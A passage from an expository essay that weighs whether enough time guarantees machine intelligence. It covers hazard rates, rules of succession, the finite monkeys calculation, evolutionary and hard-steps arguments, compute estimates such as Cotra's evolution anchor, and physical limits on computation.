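They also found that the eventual probability does go to 1 if the reduction weakens at a constant rate. If the first year's cut is a tenth, as before, but each later cut is a tenth smaller than the one before it, the cuts soon become too small to matter, and the hazard levels off at about 0.7 per cent a year. War is certain if the hazard stays at any constant level above zero for ever. The event therefore has a chance of never happening only if the hazard keeps falling towards zero fast enough.

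### Why the hazards must be conditional

The second Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard theorem of probability, sounds like the same result. It concerns a sequence of events, such as throwing a six on the first throw, on the second, and so on. If the events are independent and their probabilities add up to infinity, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen. People who argue from enough time need only one success, which is a weaker conclusion than the lemma's.

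But it also assumes independence, and without that assumption the conclusion can fail. Suppose a single coin toss decides in advance whether every year's attempt will succeed or every one will fail. Before the toss, each attempt has a 1/2 probability of success, and these probabilities add up to infinity, but there is still a 50 per cent chance that no attempt ever succeeds.

Hazards avoid the problem because each is conditional on no earlier attempt having succeeded. In the coin example, the hazard is 1/2 in the first year. If that year's attempt fails, the coin must have landed tails, so the hazard is zero from then on and the hazards sum to 1/2. The condition on the sum of hazards therefore doesn't require the attempts to be independent.

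Attempts at a new technology are rarely independent. If this year's attempts fail because a necessary idea or material is missing, next year's will probably fail for the same reason. Someone who says that a technology has "a 2 per cent chance every year" may only mean that, judging from today, an attempt in any given year has a 2 per cent chance of working. The argument from enough time depends on the stronger claim that the chance would still be 2 per cent after a thousand years of failure.

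### Is any rate of progress enough?

Some versions of the argument rely on steady improvement rather than luck. In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris (2016) argues that people will build machines with general intelligence, by which he means an ability to think flexibly across many domains. He assumes that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, and that human beings are probably nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. He says progress needn't be fast, let alone exponential, as long as it continues, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

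Progress at every step does not by itself guarantee reaching a goal, even in unlimited time. If the starting point is 0 and the goal is 1, and the first step covers 1/2 of the distance, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, every step makes progress but the total never reaches 1. If the goal were at 1.1, the total would always be more than 0.1 short of it.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) discusses a pattern like this in *The Singularity*, which examines the idea that intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones. An opponent might object that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If the halving continued indefinitely, every generation would be more intelligent than the last, but the total gain, including the first 10 per cent, would be only about 21 per cent.

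However, the total of ever-smaller steps doesn't always have a limit. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any number. It passes 1 at the third step, 10 after about 33,600 steps, and 20 after about 740 million. Harris would be right that such progress eventually reaches its goal, though a goal twice as far away can take more than 20,000 times as many steps.

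Harris therefore has to add a claim about the total. He could say that the steps never become smaller than some fixed size, or that they shrink slowly enough for the total to have no limit. He could also accept that there is a limit and argue that it lies beyond human intelligence. His third assumption, that intelligence greater than ours is possible, means that something exists beyond the goal, but not that improvements to our machines will add up to enough to reach the goal.

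One way to fill the gap is to count progress in whole tasks instead of fractions. If general intelligence consisted of a finite list of abilities, and each step permanently gave machines one more of them, any rate of progress would eventually complete the list, even if each new ability took twice as long as the one before. This assumes that machines can acquire every ability on the list, and they might never acquire the hardest one.

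Another reply is that a limit usually applies to a particular method. When one way of building machines stops improving much, researchers can look for another, which may have a higher limit. Progress would stop short of the goal only if people ran out of new methods or the gains from switching also dwindled. This is a good reason not to infer a permanent limit from a slowdown in one method, but it doesn't prove that people will keep finding better ones.

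Evidence of diminishing returns is less damaging to Harris's argument than it may seem, because it points to slow progress rather than progress that stops short. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports a finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, and nobody thinks that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. But linear gains add the same amount in each period, so they eventually pass any fixed level. Even if hardware began to grow only linearly, the same relationship would give logarithmic gains. Each would be smaller than the last, shrinking much as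 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 do, but their total would have no upper limit. The main problem the finding raises for Harris is that each equal gain requires multiplying the hardware again, which can't go on for ever if the supply of hardware is limited.

Harris also objects to people who dismiss the risks of such machines because they are 50 or 100 years away. He calls references to the time horizon a "total non sequitur", since nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build the machines safely. That is a reasonable answer to somebody who agrees the machines will arrive in 50 years. But if the rate of progress doesn't matter to his argument, the argument is equally compatible with arrival in 50,000 years, and we can't use it to decide how soon to prepare.

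### What if the thing is impossible?

So far the hazards have been given in advance. In practice people have to estimate them, often from a record that contains nothing except failures. The classic method is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* trials that have all failed, the rule gives the next trial a probability of success of

1/(*n* + 2).

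The chance of success on the next trial is 1/2 before any trials, 1/3 after one failure and 1/101 after 99. These are the hazards of 1/(*t* + 1) from earlier, with trials in place of years. Their sum is infinite, so anyone who uses the rule must treat eventual success as certain, however many failures there have been.

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace this to the rule's starting assumption. Laplace's uniform prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any trials, makes the unknown chance of success per trial equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Because that range contains infinitely many values, any single value, including exactly 0, has a probability of zero. Under this prior, the chance of success is therefore certain to be above zero, and even a tiny chance makes success certain over endless trials.

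A good test of Laplace's rule is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is 5 + 3. Computers have checked all the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸, about 2 × 10¹⁸ numbers, and found no exception. If we treat each number as a trial and an exception as a success, the rule implies an even chance of an exception among the next 2 × 10¹⁸ even numbers, and certainty that one will turn up eventually. Mathematicians who expect the conjecture to be true plainly don't reason this way. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys complained that the confidence the rule allows in a general law "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

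The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy, described by Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*. In a paper published in 1932, Haldane gave some prior probability, *k*, to the hypothesis that the chance of success is exactly zero, and spread the rest over the other values. If the rest is spread evenly, the probability that the chance is zero after *n* failures becomes

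(*n* + 1)*k* / (*nk* + 1).

Suppose someone initially gives a 10 per cent probability to an event being impossible, then watches 99 trials fail. If the event is impossible, all 99 trials were certain to fail. If it is possible, and every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely at the start, the probability of 99 straight failures was 1 in 100. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the failures gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "impossible" and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "possible". The probability that the event is impossible is now 0.1/0.109, or about 92 per cent.

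Laplace's rule gives an even chance of at least one success in the next 100 trials, whereas this person gives it about 4 per cent. Their probability of success at any time in the future has dropped from 90 to 8 per cent. No missed date can refute a claim that something will eventually happen, but a run of failures makes the claim less probable for anyone who began with some doubt. Haldane showed that enough failures push the probability that success is impossible towards 1, however small it was at the start.

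The figure of 92 per cent depends heavily on the uniform prior, which gives the first trial a 50 per cent chance of success if success is possible at all. A long run of failures is then very unlikely unless success is impossible. Wagenmakers and colleagues also work out the result for priors under which success is rarer. With a prior that gives the first trial a 1 per cent chance, 99 failures in a row have a probability of 1/2 even if success is possible, and the same 10 per cent doubt rises only to about 18 per cent. People who initially expected a technology to be hard should therefore be much less discouraged by early failures than people who expected it to be easy.

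The calculation also requires trials that could have succeeded. One of Haldane's examples of a well-supported negative belief was that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1, since chemists knew of very large samples that seemed to contain none. In the same winter that the Cambridge Philosophical Society heard Haldane's paper, the American chemist Harold Urey announced the discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2. Roughly one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, so the samples had contained many such atoms. Earlier chemists had no method sensitive enough to detect them, so their failure to find any was very weak evidence that none existed.

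Years in which nobody makes a serious attempt are no better as evidence. If only nine of the 99 years contained a real trial, the 10 per cent doubt should rise to about 53 per cent instead of 92, and if none did, it should stay at 10. Several teams that make the same mistake arguably count as only one trial. For machine intelligence, it isn't obvious what to count as a trial. In Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson tries years, researcher-years and computing power, but grants that treating them as trials is "not literally true".

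### Typing monkeys with a deadline

Even where success is certainly possible and the hazard never falls, a finite stretch of time may be far too short. The standard illustration of unlimited time is the infinite monkey theorem, often credited to the mathematician Émile Borel. According to the theorem, a monkey pressing typewriter keys at random forever is certain to produce the complete works of Shakespeare. Each block of keystrokes has the same tiny, independent chance of being the right one, so the conditions of the second Borel–Cantelli lemma hold.

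Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, calculated what happens if the monkeys have only the lifetime of the universe. They assumed a keyboard with 30 keys, each equally likely at every press. The typists are chimpanzees who each press one key per second without stopping, over a working life of a billion seconds, or just over 30 years. They assumed that the present population of about 200,000 would stay constant for 10¹⁰⁰ years, until the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. Under these assumptions, the chimpanzees would make about 6 × 10¹¹² keystrokes in total.

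A chimpanzee typing at random has about a 5 per cent chance of producing "Bananas" in its lifetime. The 23-character sentence "I chimp, therefore I am" takes about 10³⁴ keystrokes on average. All the chimpanzees now alive have about a 2 in 10²⁰ chance of typing it before they die, but their successors would almost certainly do so before the heat death of the universe. The children's book *Curious George*, at around 1,800 words, would take about 10 to the power of 15,155 keystrokes, and its chance of ever appearing is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 15,000. The complete works of Shakespeare, at nearly 885,000 words, would take an average of about 10 to the power of 7.4 million keystrokes.

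By the same arithmetic, the chimpanzees would probably produce a text chosen beforehand only if it had no more than about 76 characters, or some thirteen words. Each further character makes the task 30 times as hard, so a universe that lasted a trillion times as long would add only about eight characters to that limit. No plausible change to the number of chimpanzees or their typing speed would make much difference either.

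Woodcock and Falletta's result is compatible with the infinite monkey theorem, although they present it as a contradiction. The theorem assumes unlimited time, while their result is for a fixed amount. Woodcock accepts this in remarks quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, saying that the infinite version is true but has "no relevance to our own universe".

The task is hard for the chimpanzees because they must get the whole text right in a single attempt. If they could keep each correct character and retry only the rest, as in the second word-guessing game, a single chimpanzee would finish the complete works in a little under five years.

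## Does evolution's success show that engineers will build machine intelligence?

Evolution got from single cells to humans by keeping its partial successes, and people who expect machine intelligence often treat this as their best evidence. They argue that because a process without foresight produced human intelligence, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

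Moravec (1978), a roboticist, compares the problem with flight in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and people then surpassed them within a few decades. He concludes that if nature has produced something, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. Chalmers argues from two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long. By "before long" he means within centuries, barring disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

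The argument from evolution's success has two conclusions, which need different evidence. The weaker conclusion is that machine intelligence is possible in principle. A single example, even a fluke, is enough to show that matter can be intelligent, and anyone who thinks brains are physical systems has little reason to suppose that only evolution could assemble one. The stronger conclusion is that engineers will build machine intelligence reasonably soon, which depends on how hard evolution's task was and how much better engineers are at it.

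Moravec's own forecast shows how badly people can misjudge when machine intelligence will arrive. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations to a million-pixel image every second. One such operation took 160 seconds on the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, so the machine was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec thought engineers could close a gap of that size in ten years and machines might equal people by the next decade, but machines did not equal people by then. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), probably by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had already objected that with the ideas then current, even a billion times the processing power might not be enough.

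Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* presents a sceptic about flying machines, who argues that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, so engineers might also have to tweak their blueprints after every generation of crashes. The essay's historical data vindicate the sceptic's opponent, who had forecast flight from the power-to-weight ratio of engines. But flight is a single case, and people choose it as the analogy for machine intelligence because it worked.

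### Dennett's doubt about the cost

In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, Dennett (1994) accepts that conscious robots are possible in principle but doubts that anyone will build one. His best reason for thinking that robots might become conscious is that people are conscious and are themselves "a sort of robot", physical mechanisms designed by natural selection. Unlike a perpetual motion machine, a conscious robot would break no law of nature. Yet he wouldn't bet against those who say that nobody will ever build one, because conscious robots "probably will always simply cost too much to make". He compares them to a gall bladder, which is made only of atoms but which nobody will ever assemble atom by atom.

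Dennett accepts premise 1 of the argument from enough time but disputes premise 2. He argues that the hazard would stay close to zero because nobody would pay for a serious attempt.

However, his subject is consciousness, and a machine might match people across most intellectual tasks without being conscious. His doubt applies to machine intelligence only if those tasks require most of the same expensive machinery.

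Dennett also gives the best reply to his own doubt. If a robot needed all the complexity of a human body, with its billions of cells, building one would be beyond the world's scientific and engineering resources for millennia. But he doubts that a robot would need all that, since artificial heart valves work very well and are far simpler than natural ones. He had made a related point in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), answering the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who feared that if no master program lies behind the mind, it could contain an astronomical number of separate tricks. Dennett replied that this is only the worst case. Because natural selection works by tinkering, he expected the mind to mix elegant solutions with makeshift ones, and he thought the way to find out how many it contains was to build models and test them. So it was still unknown whether building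 a mind would take too much work to be feasible.

In 1994 Dennett was helping with such a test. Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein were leading a team at MIT that was building Cog, a life-size humanoid robot with no legs, which would learn from experience during a long artificial infancy. Dennett thought the hope that Cog could retrace millions of years of evolution in a few months or years was "not so outrageous", though he added that "we are all rather outrageous people". Engineers could copy whatever one version of Cog learned into the next. No living lineage can inherit acquired skills that way, and he thought the gain in speed would be tremendous, though incalculable. The team could also fix obvious faults and help the robot when it got stuck.

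Cog's computing hardware was roughly equal to 64 Macintosh II computers. Dennett called this a big wager and said the project would be hopeless if the team had been too optimistic by even a factor of ten. MIT ended the project around 2003, with Cog still far short of human abilities.

In a 2017 Financial Times interview, Dennett still called people robots made of robots and held that a machine could be conscious in principle, but he said that we would be better off with tools than with colleagues. He developed this idea in an essay for the collection *Possible Minds* (2019). If others agree with him, the yearly chance that someone builds a conscious machine will stay low for lack of demand, even if the cost falls.

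### Why every observer finds that evolution succeeded

The case for "soon" assumes that evolution's task wasn't extraordinarily difficult, and the obvious evidence for this is that evolution succeeded. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) uses two scenarios to explain why this evidence is weaker than it looks. In the first, workable designs for intelligence are common and small improvements lead to them, so human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the second, such designs are rare and isolated, so human-level intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

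In both scenarios, everyone who can study their own origins lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. They would find this whether intelligence was easy or nearly impossible to evolve, so finding it doesn't seem to favour either scenario. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. It doesn't weaken the modest conclusion, because a fluke is still possible, but it casts doubt on the ambitious one, because engineers who had to match a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ fluke by trial and error would never finish.

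How serious the threat is depends on an unsettled philosophical question. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers of some chosen kind. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. God creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because those rooms hold everyone created after heads but only 1 per cent of the people created after tails. Self-indication makes tails 100 times as likely before you learn which rooms you might be in, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails are equally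 likely.

The evolutionary argument succeeds if we accept self-indication. Easy evolution produces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people like us, so self-indication makes it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely relative to hard evolution. Even if all the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. That is a very strong conclusion to draw from one's own existence. The principle also implies that anyone who gives any chance to there being infinitely many observers like us must be certain that there are. Some philosophers accept these consequences, but others reject the principle because of them.

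*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises another objection to the selection effect, which concerns the origin of life but has the same structure. The astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire argues that we should judge the probability of life on Earth as though we didn't yet know that it had arisen. Judged that way, life on Earth was more probable if life starts easily, so its existence is evidence that life does. Self-indication favours the same kind of conclusion, and people who think that observers should take their own existence for granted will reject Whitmire's argument for similar reasons.

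### Clever animals outside our own line

Someone who uses only self-sampling can still learn from facts that the selection effect doesn't guarantee, such as the existence of clever octopuses. All observers must find that their own ancestors became intelligent, whether or not other animals did too.

Moravec, Shulman and Bostrom therefore rely on convergence, as Conway Morris did. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The elephant line separated from ours about 100 million years ago.

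Such repeated success leaves less room for hidden luck, but still some. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists several remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, or the step from crow or chimpanzee to human may be the hard one. The wormlike ancestor may, by a stroke of luck that all its descendants share, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Octopus intelligence might also be a dead end, like a chess program that beats everyone at chess but that programmers can't easily extend to other tasks.

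Only one surviving species has covered the last stretch to technological intelligence, so convergent evolution can't show that it was easy. The lack of rivals isn't good evidence that it was hard, though, because humans have wiped out many species and occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user. If the first technological species usually prevents a second from evolving, most such species will be alone, however easy the last stretch is.

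### Carter's hard steps

Intelligent observers took over four billion years to evolve on Earth. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared this with how long the Sun would keep the planet habitable, which he put at about ten billion years. The two times differ by a factor of only about two, which seemed a strange coincidence because the evolution of intelligence and the lifetime of a star depend on different processes.

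*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) supports the idea that unrelated timescales rarely match. Of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, only 38 are within a factor of ten of one year. Across three such comparisons, an average of 2.6 per cent of timescales matched within a factor of ten.

Carter considered how long intelligence would typically take to evolve if nothing cut the process short. If the typical time were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. A typical time close to the Sun's lifetime would be an unexplained coincidence. If the typical time were much longer, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would usually produce them late. This last case fits our own late appearance on Earth, so Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare.

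He proposed that our evolution had required a few "hard steps", each with an average wait longer than the time available. For a step like that, the chance of success in any stretch of time is roughly proportional to the length of the stretch. If *n* such steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. On planets where they are all completed before the habitable period *T* ends, the chance that the last one comes by time *t* is therefore

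(*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

More recent estimates give the Earth only about another billion years of habitability, so roughly four-fifths of its time has gone. The formula shows how surprising it would be to finish so early if there were many hard steps:

| Hard steps | Average share of the time used | Chance of finishing with a fifth or more left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% |
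| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 20 | 95% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 2 in 10 billion |

This helps the evolutionary argument because it rules out a history with hundreds of extremely unlikely events. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

But the formula contains no term for how hard each step is. The economist Robin Hanson explains why with a puzzle about locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about people who succeed. The easy locks take about as long as we would expect. The hard ones all seem to take about the same time, because anyone who spent much longer on one ran out of time, and we don't hear about them. Shulman and Bostrom note that even a lock expected to take a million years to pick would take only 0.2 or 0.3 of an hour on average in the successful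 cases.

Most of the difficulty could therefore lie in a single step. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a model in which intelligence has an easy part, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard part, which contains most of the complexity. A crude substitute serves in place of the hard part for a long time, until the hard part itself appears "out of the blue" by luck. Any observer would find this luck in their past, because observers could not exist without it. The timing evidence does not rule out this model.

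### A late start instead of a lucky one

Carter dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves quickly because he could think of no reason why ours should have been delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that Earth historians can easily think of reasons, such as a lack of oxygen. Judging by the highest settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, when some 91 per cent of the Earth's history so far had passed. Open fires need about 88 per cent. On this view, our species appeared late because conditions on Earth were unsuitable earlier.

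Defenders of hard steps can point out that several crucial innovations seem to have happened only once, as very improbable events would. The usual candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues suggest that the first lineage to make an innovation may instead have occupied the niche and shut out later lineages, or changed the environment so that the innovation could not arise again. Early photosynthesis, for instance, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

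Other origins may have left no trace. Biologists long thought that a complex cell had captured a photosynthetic bacterium only once, in the event that gave rise to the chloroplasts of plants. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing independently, only 90 to 140 million years ago. Three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that such a capture had happened twice.

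Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. Their model depends on the rise of oxygen having been likely, and nobody knows whether it was. If it was a fluke, the outcome still depended on luck, but in geology rather than biology. They propose testing the models by studying the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on the older planets.

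There is already some evidence about one candidate, the origin of life. Life appeared early on Earth, but that alone proves little, because observers who need four billion years to evolve can exist only where life started early. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) accounts for this and still finds odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly under Earth-like conditions.

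If Mills and colleagues are right, our late arrival is evidence neither that intelligence is hard to evolve nor that it is easy. Some of the steps hardly matter to engineers, who don't have to start life or oxygenate an atmosphere. They need to know how hard it was to get from simple nervous systems to human minds, and clever animals are more useful evidence of that than timing is.

Engineers may also be able to avoid the search altogether by copying the brain, just as a safe's combination that is almost impossible to guess may be easy to copy from a piece of paper. Chalmers argues separately that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that such a simulation would be intelligent. This argument doesn't depend on how lucky evolution was, but it does require us to read the brain's design, which may be hard for other reasons. Shulman and Bostrom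 point out that even if evolution found intelligence without much luck, it doesn't follow that engineers will find it soon. We would also need independent grounds for optimism about engineers, and if those were strong enough, we wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

### The cost of repeating evolution

One way to avoid relying on engineers' cleverness is to suppose that they rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. They assumed that 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, each with 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. They then supposed that a computer simulates a billion years of these nervous systems in one year.

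The computation required depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. A very simple model uses about 1,000 operations per second, and an electrically realistic one uses about 1.2 million. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than the realistic one, and more abstract models need up to 1,000 times less than the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP over a year (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). The lower end looks like a mistake, because their inputs multiply to at least 10³⁴ operations per second, or about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP over a year.

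The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and even a century of progress at that rate would not have closed the gap.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made a similar estimate in a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She multiplied the time since neurons evolved, on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation done by all the nervous systems alive at once, which she put at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP per second. The result, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, became known as the "evolution anchor". Cotra meant it as a rough upper bound on the computing needed to train transformative AI, and gave it only a tenth of the weight in her forecast. She reasoned that developers could copy evolution's method if all else failed, but would probably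 find one that needed less computing well before then.

Shulman and Bostrom list reasons to expect engineers to be far more efficient than evolution. Evolution didn't select specifically for intelligence, much of the selection came from contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Engineers could select for intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom found no good way to tell whether the efficiency gain would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

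The computation required could also exceed the supposed upper limit for other reasons. The estimates cover nervous systems but not the animals' environment, which engineers would also have to simulate. A simplified virtual world might be enough, but simulating one accurately down to the smallest particles would take an infeasible amount of computation. Critics have also raised the problem of observation selection effects. If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, repeating the Earth's computation once would probably fail, and a reliable method would need about a million times as much.

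Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of the dangers of AI, made a different criticism in 2021. He argued that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount evolution used is almost useless for predicting how much engineers will need. This argument weakens forecasts that treat 10⁴¹ FLOP as a likely requirement more than those that treat it as an upper limit.

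The largest published estimates of the computing used to train an AI system are far lower than Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, put xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times as large. The computing used for the largest training runs has been growing four- or fivefold a year. At the fivefold rate, it would reach Cotra's figure in about 20 years.

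It's hard to see how that growth could last. If computers still take 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful for the same money, better hardware increases the computing power of the largest run only about 1.4-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 3.5 has to come from higher spending or something else. Suppose, as a round figure, that a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs $500 million. If spending on the largest run grew 3.5-fold a year, it would exceed the world economy's current output, about $110 trillion a year, within ten years. If spending levelled off at 1 per cent of that output, reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 73 years in total. Faster progress in hardware would shorten this, and better algorithms would lower the target.

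Forecasters who expect machine intelligence soon are assuming that it will take far less computation than evolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect it within one to four years. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in four years. If a run of that size were enough, engineers would have needed about 300 billion times less computation than Cotra attributed to evolution.

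## Which obstacles does no amount of time remove?

Computing that would bankrupt the world today may be affordable in a century, but some technologies will stay too expensive no matter how long people wait. Other obstacles have nothing to do with price and can come from logic, physical law, limited resources or missing knowledge.

The standard example of a logical impossibility is a general solution to the halting problem, which would be a program that takes any program and its input and correctly determines whether that program eventually stops or runs for ever. Suppose somebody has written such a program, *H*. They could use it to write another program, *D*, which takes the text of a program and runs *H* to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. *D* then runs for ever if the result is "stops", and stops if the result is "runs for ever". When *D* receives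 its own text, *H* therefore gives the wrong result for *D*. Alan Turing proved a result of this kind in 1936, and it applies to every program that anyone could ever write. Programmers can still work out whether many particular programs stop, but no single method works for all of them.

A perpetual motion machine, which would do work forever without a supply of energy, is logically possible but would violate the conservation of energy. Waiting would help only if that law turned out to be false. Anything that logic or physical law forbids is impossible in principle, so the argument from enough time fails at premise 1.

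A lack of resources does not contradict premise 1. The task breaks no law of physics, but it takes more energy or matter than anyone could obtain. The chimpanzees face this obstacle if they type Shakespeare by chance. However, the resources needed usually depend on the method, and the chimpanzees would have enough if they kept their correct letters. The obstacle is permanent only if every possible method needs more resources than anyone could obtain.

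Missing knowledge is the only one of these obstacles that time and effort can clearly remove. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) gives the example of calculus, which our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined but their descendants invented. Even so, people may stop searching before they find the knowledge they need.

### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum price for one basic step in computing. A bit is a memory cell that holds either 0 or 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell could have been in two states beforehand and can be in only one afterwards, which lowers its entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell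 loses. They do so by absorbing heat, and at temperature *T* the least heat that will do is

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

That is a tiny amount of energy, but a computation can require a great many erasures. Some encryption systems use 256-bit keys, which have 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values. If a computer at room temperature stepped through them all and erased one bit at each step, it would need at least 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so the search would use the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10²² years, roughly two trillion times the age of the universe. Cooling the computer to 3 kelvin would cut the energy needed to a hundredth, which is still far too much.

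One of the two ways around this energy requirement is to avoid erasing information. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) discusses reversible computers as a way for a civilisation to keep computing in a dying universe. Their logic gates can run backwards, so no information is lost and Landauer's minimum doesn't apply. Erasure would still require that minimum energy, so a reversible computer has to store its intermediate results or undo the steps that produced them. A reversible counter could in theory step through all the keys without having to use Landauer's minimum energy, although nobody knows how to build one on anything like that scale.

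The other is to find a method with fewer steps. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover published a search procedure for quantum computers that would find the right key in roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. At one erasure per step, this would take a minimum of about 10¹⁸ joules, less energy than the world uses in a day. A real quantum computer would need vastly more. Still, finding the key never required the energy needed to try every key one by one, so an obstacle that seems to be a lack of resources can turn out to be ignorance of a better method.

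### How much can anyone ever compute?

Reversible computers still face other limits, including one on speed. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) examines how much any physical system could compute. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* can change from one state to a fully distinguishable one at most 4*E*/*h* times per second, where *h* is Planck's constant. If a one-kilogram computer could devote all its mass-energy to computing, it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. It would still take about 7 × 10¹⁸ years to step through 2²⁵⁶ states, but a computer with the mass of the Earth would finish in under a minute, so the speed limit alone doesn't make the count impossible.

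In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same reasoning to all matter in the observable universe and found that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang.

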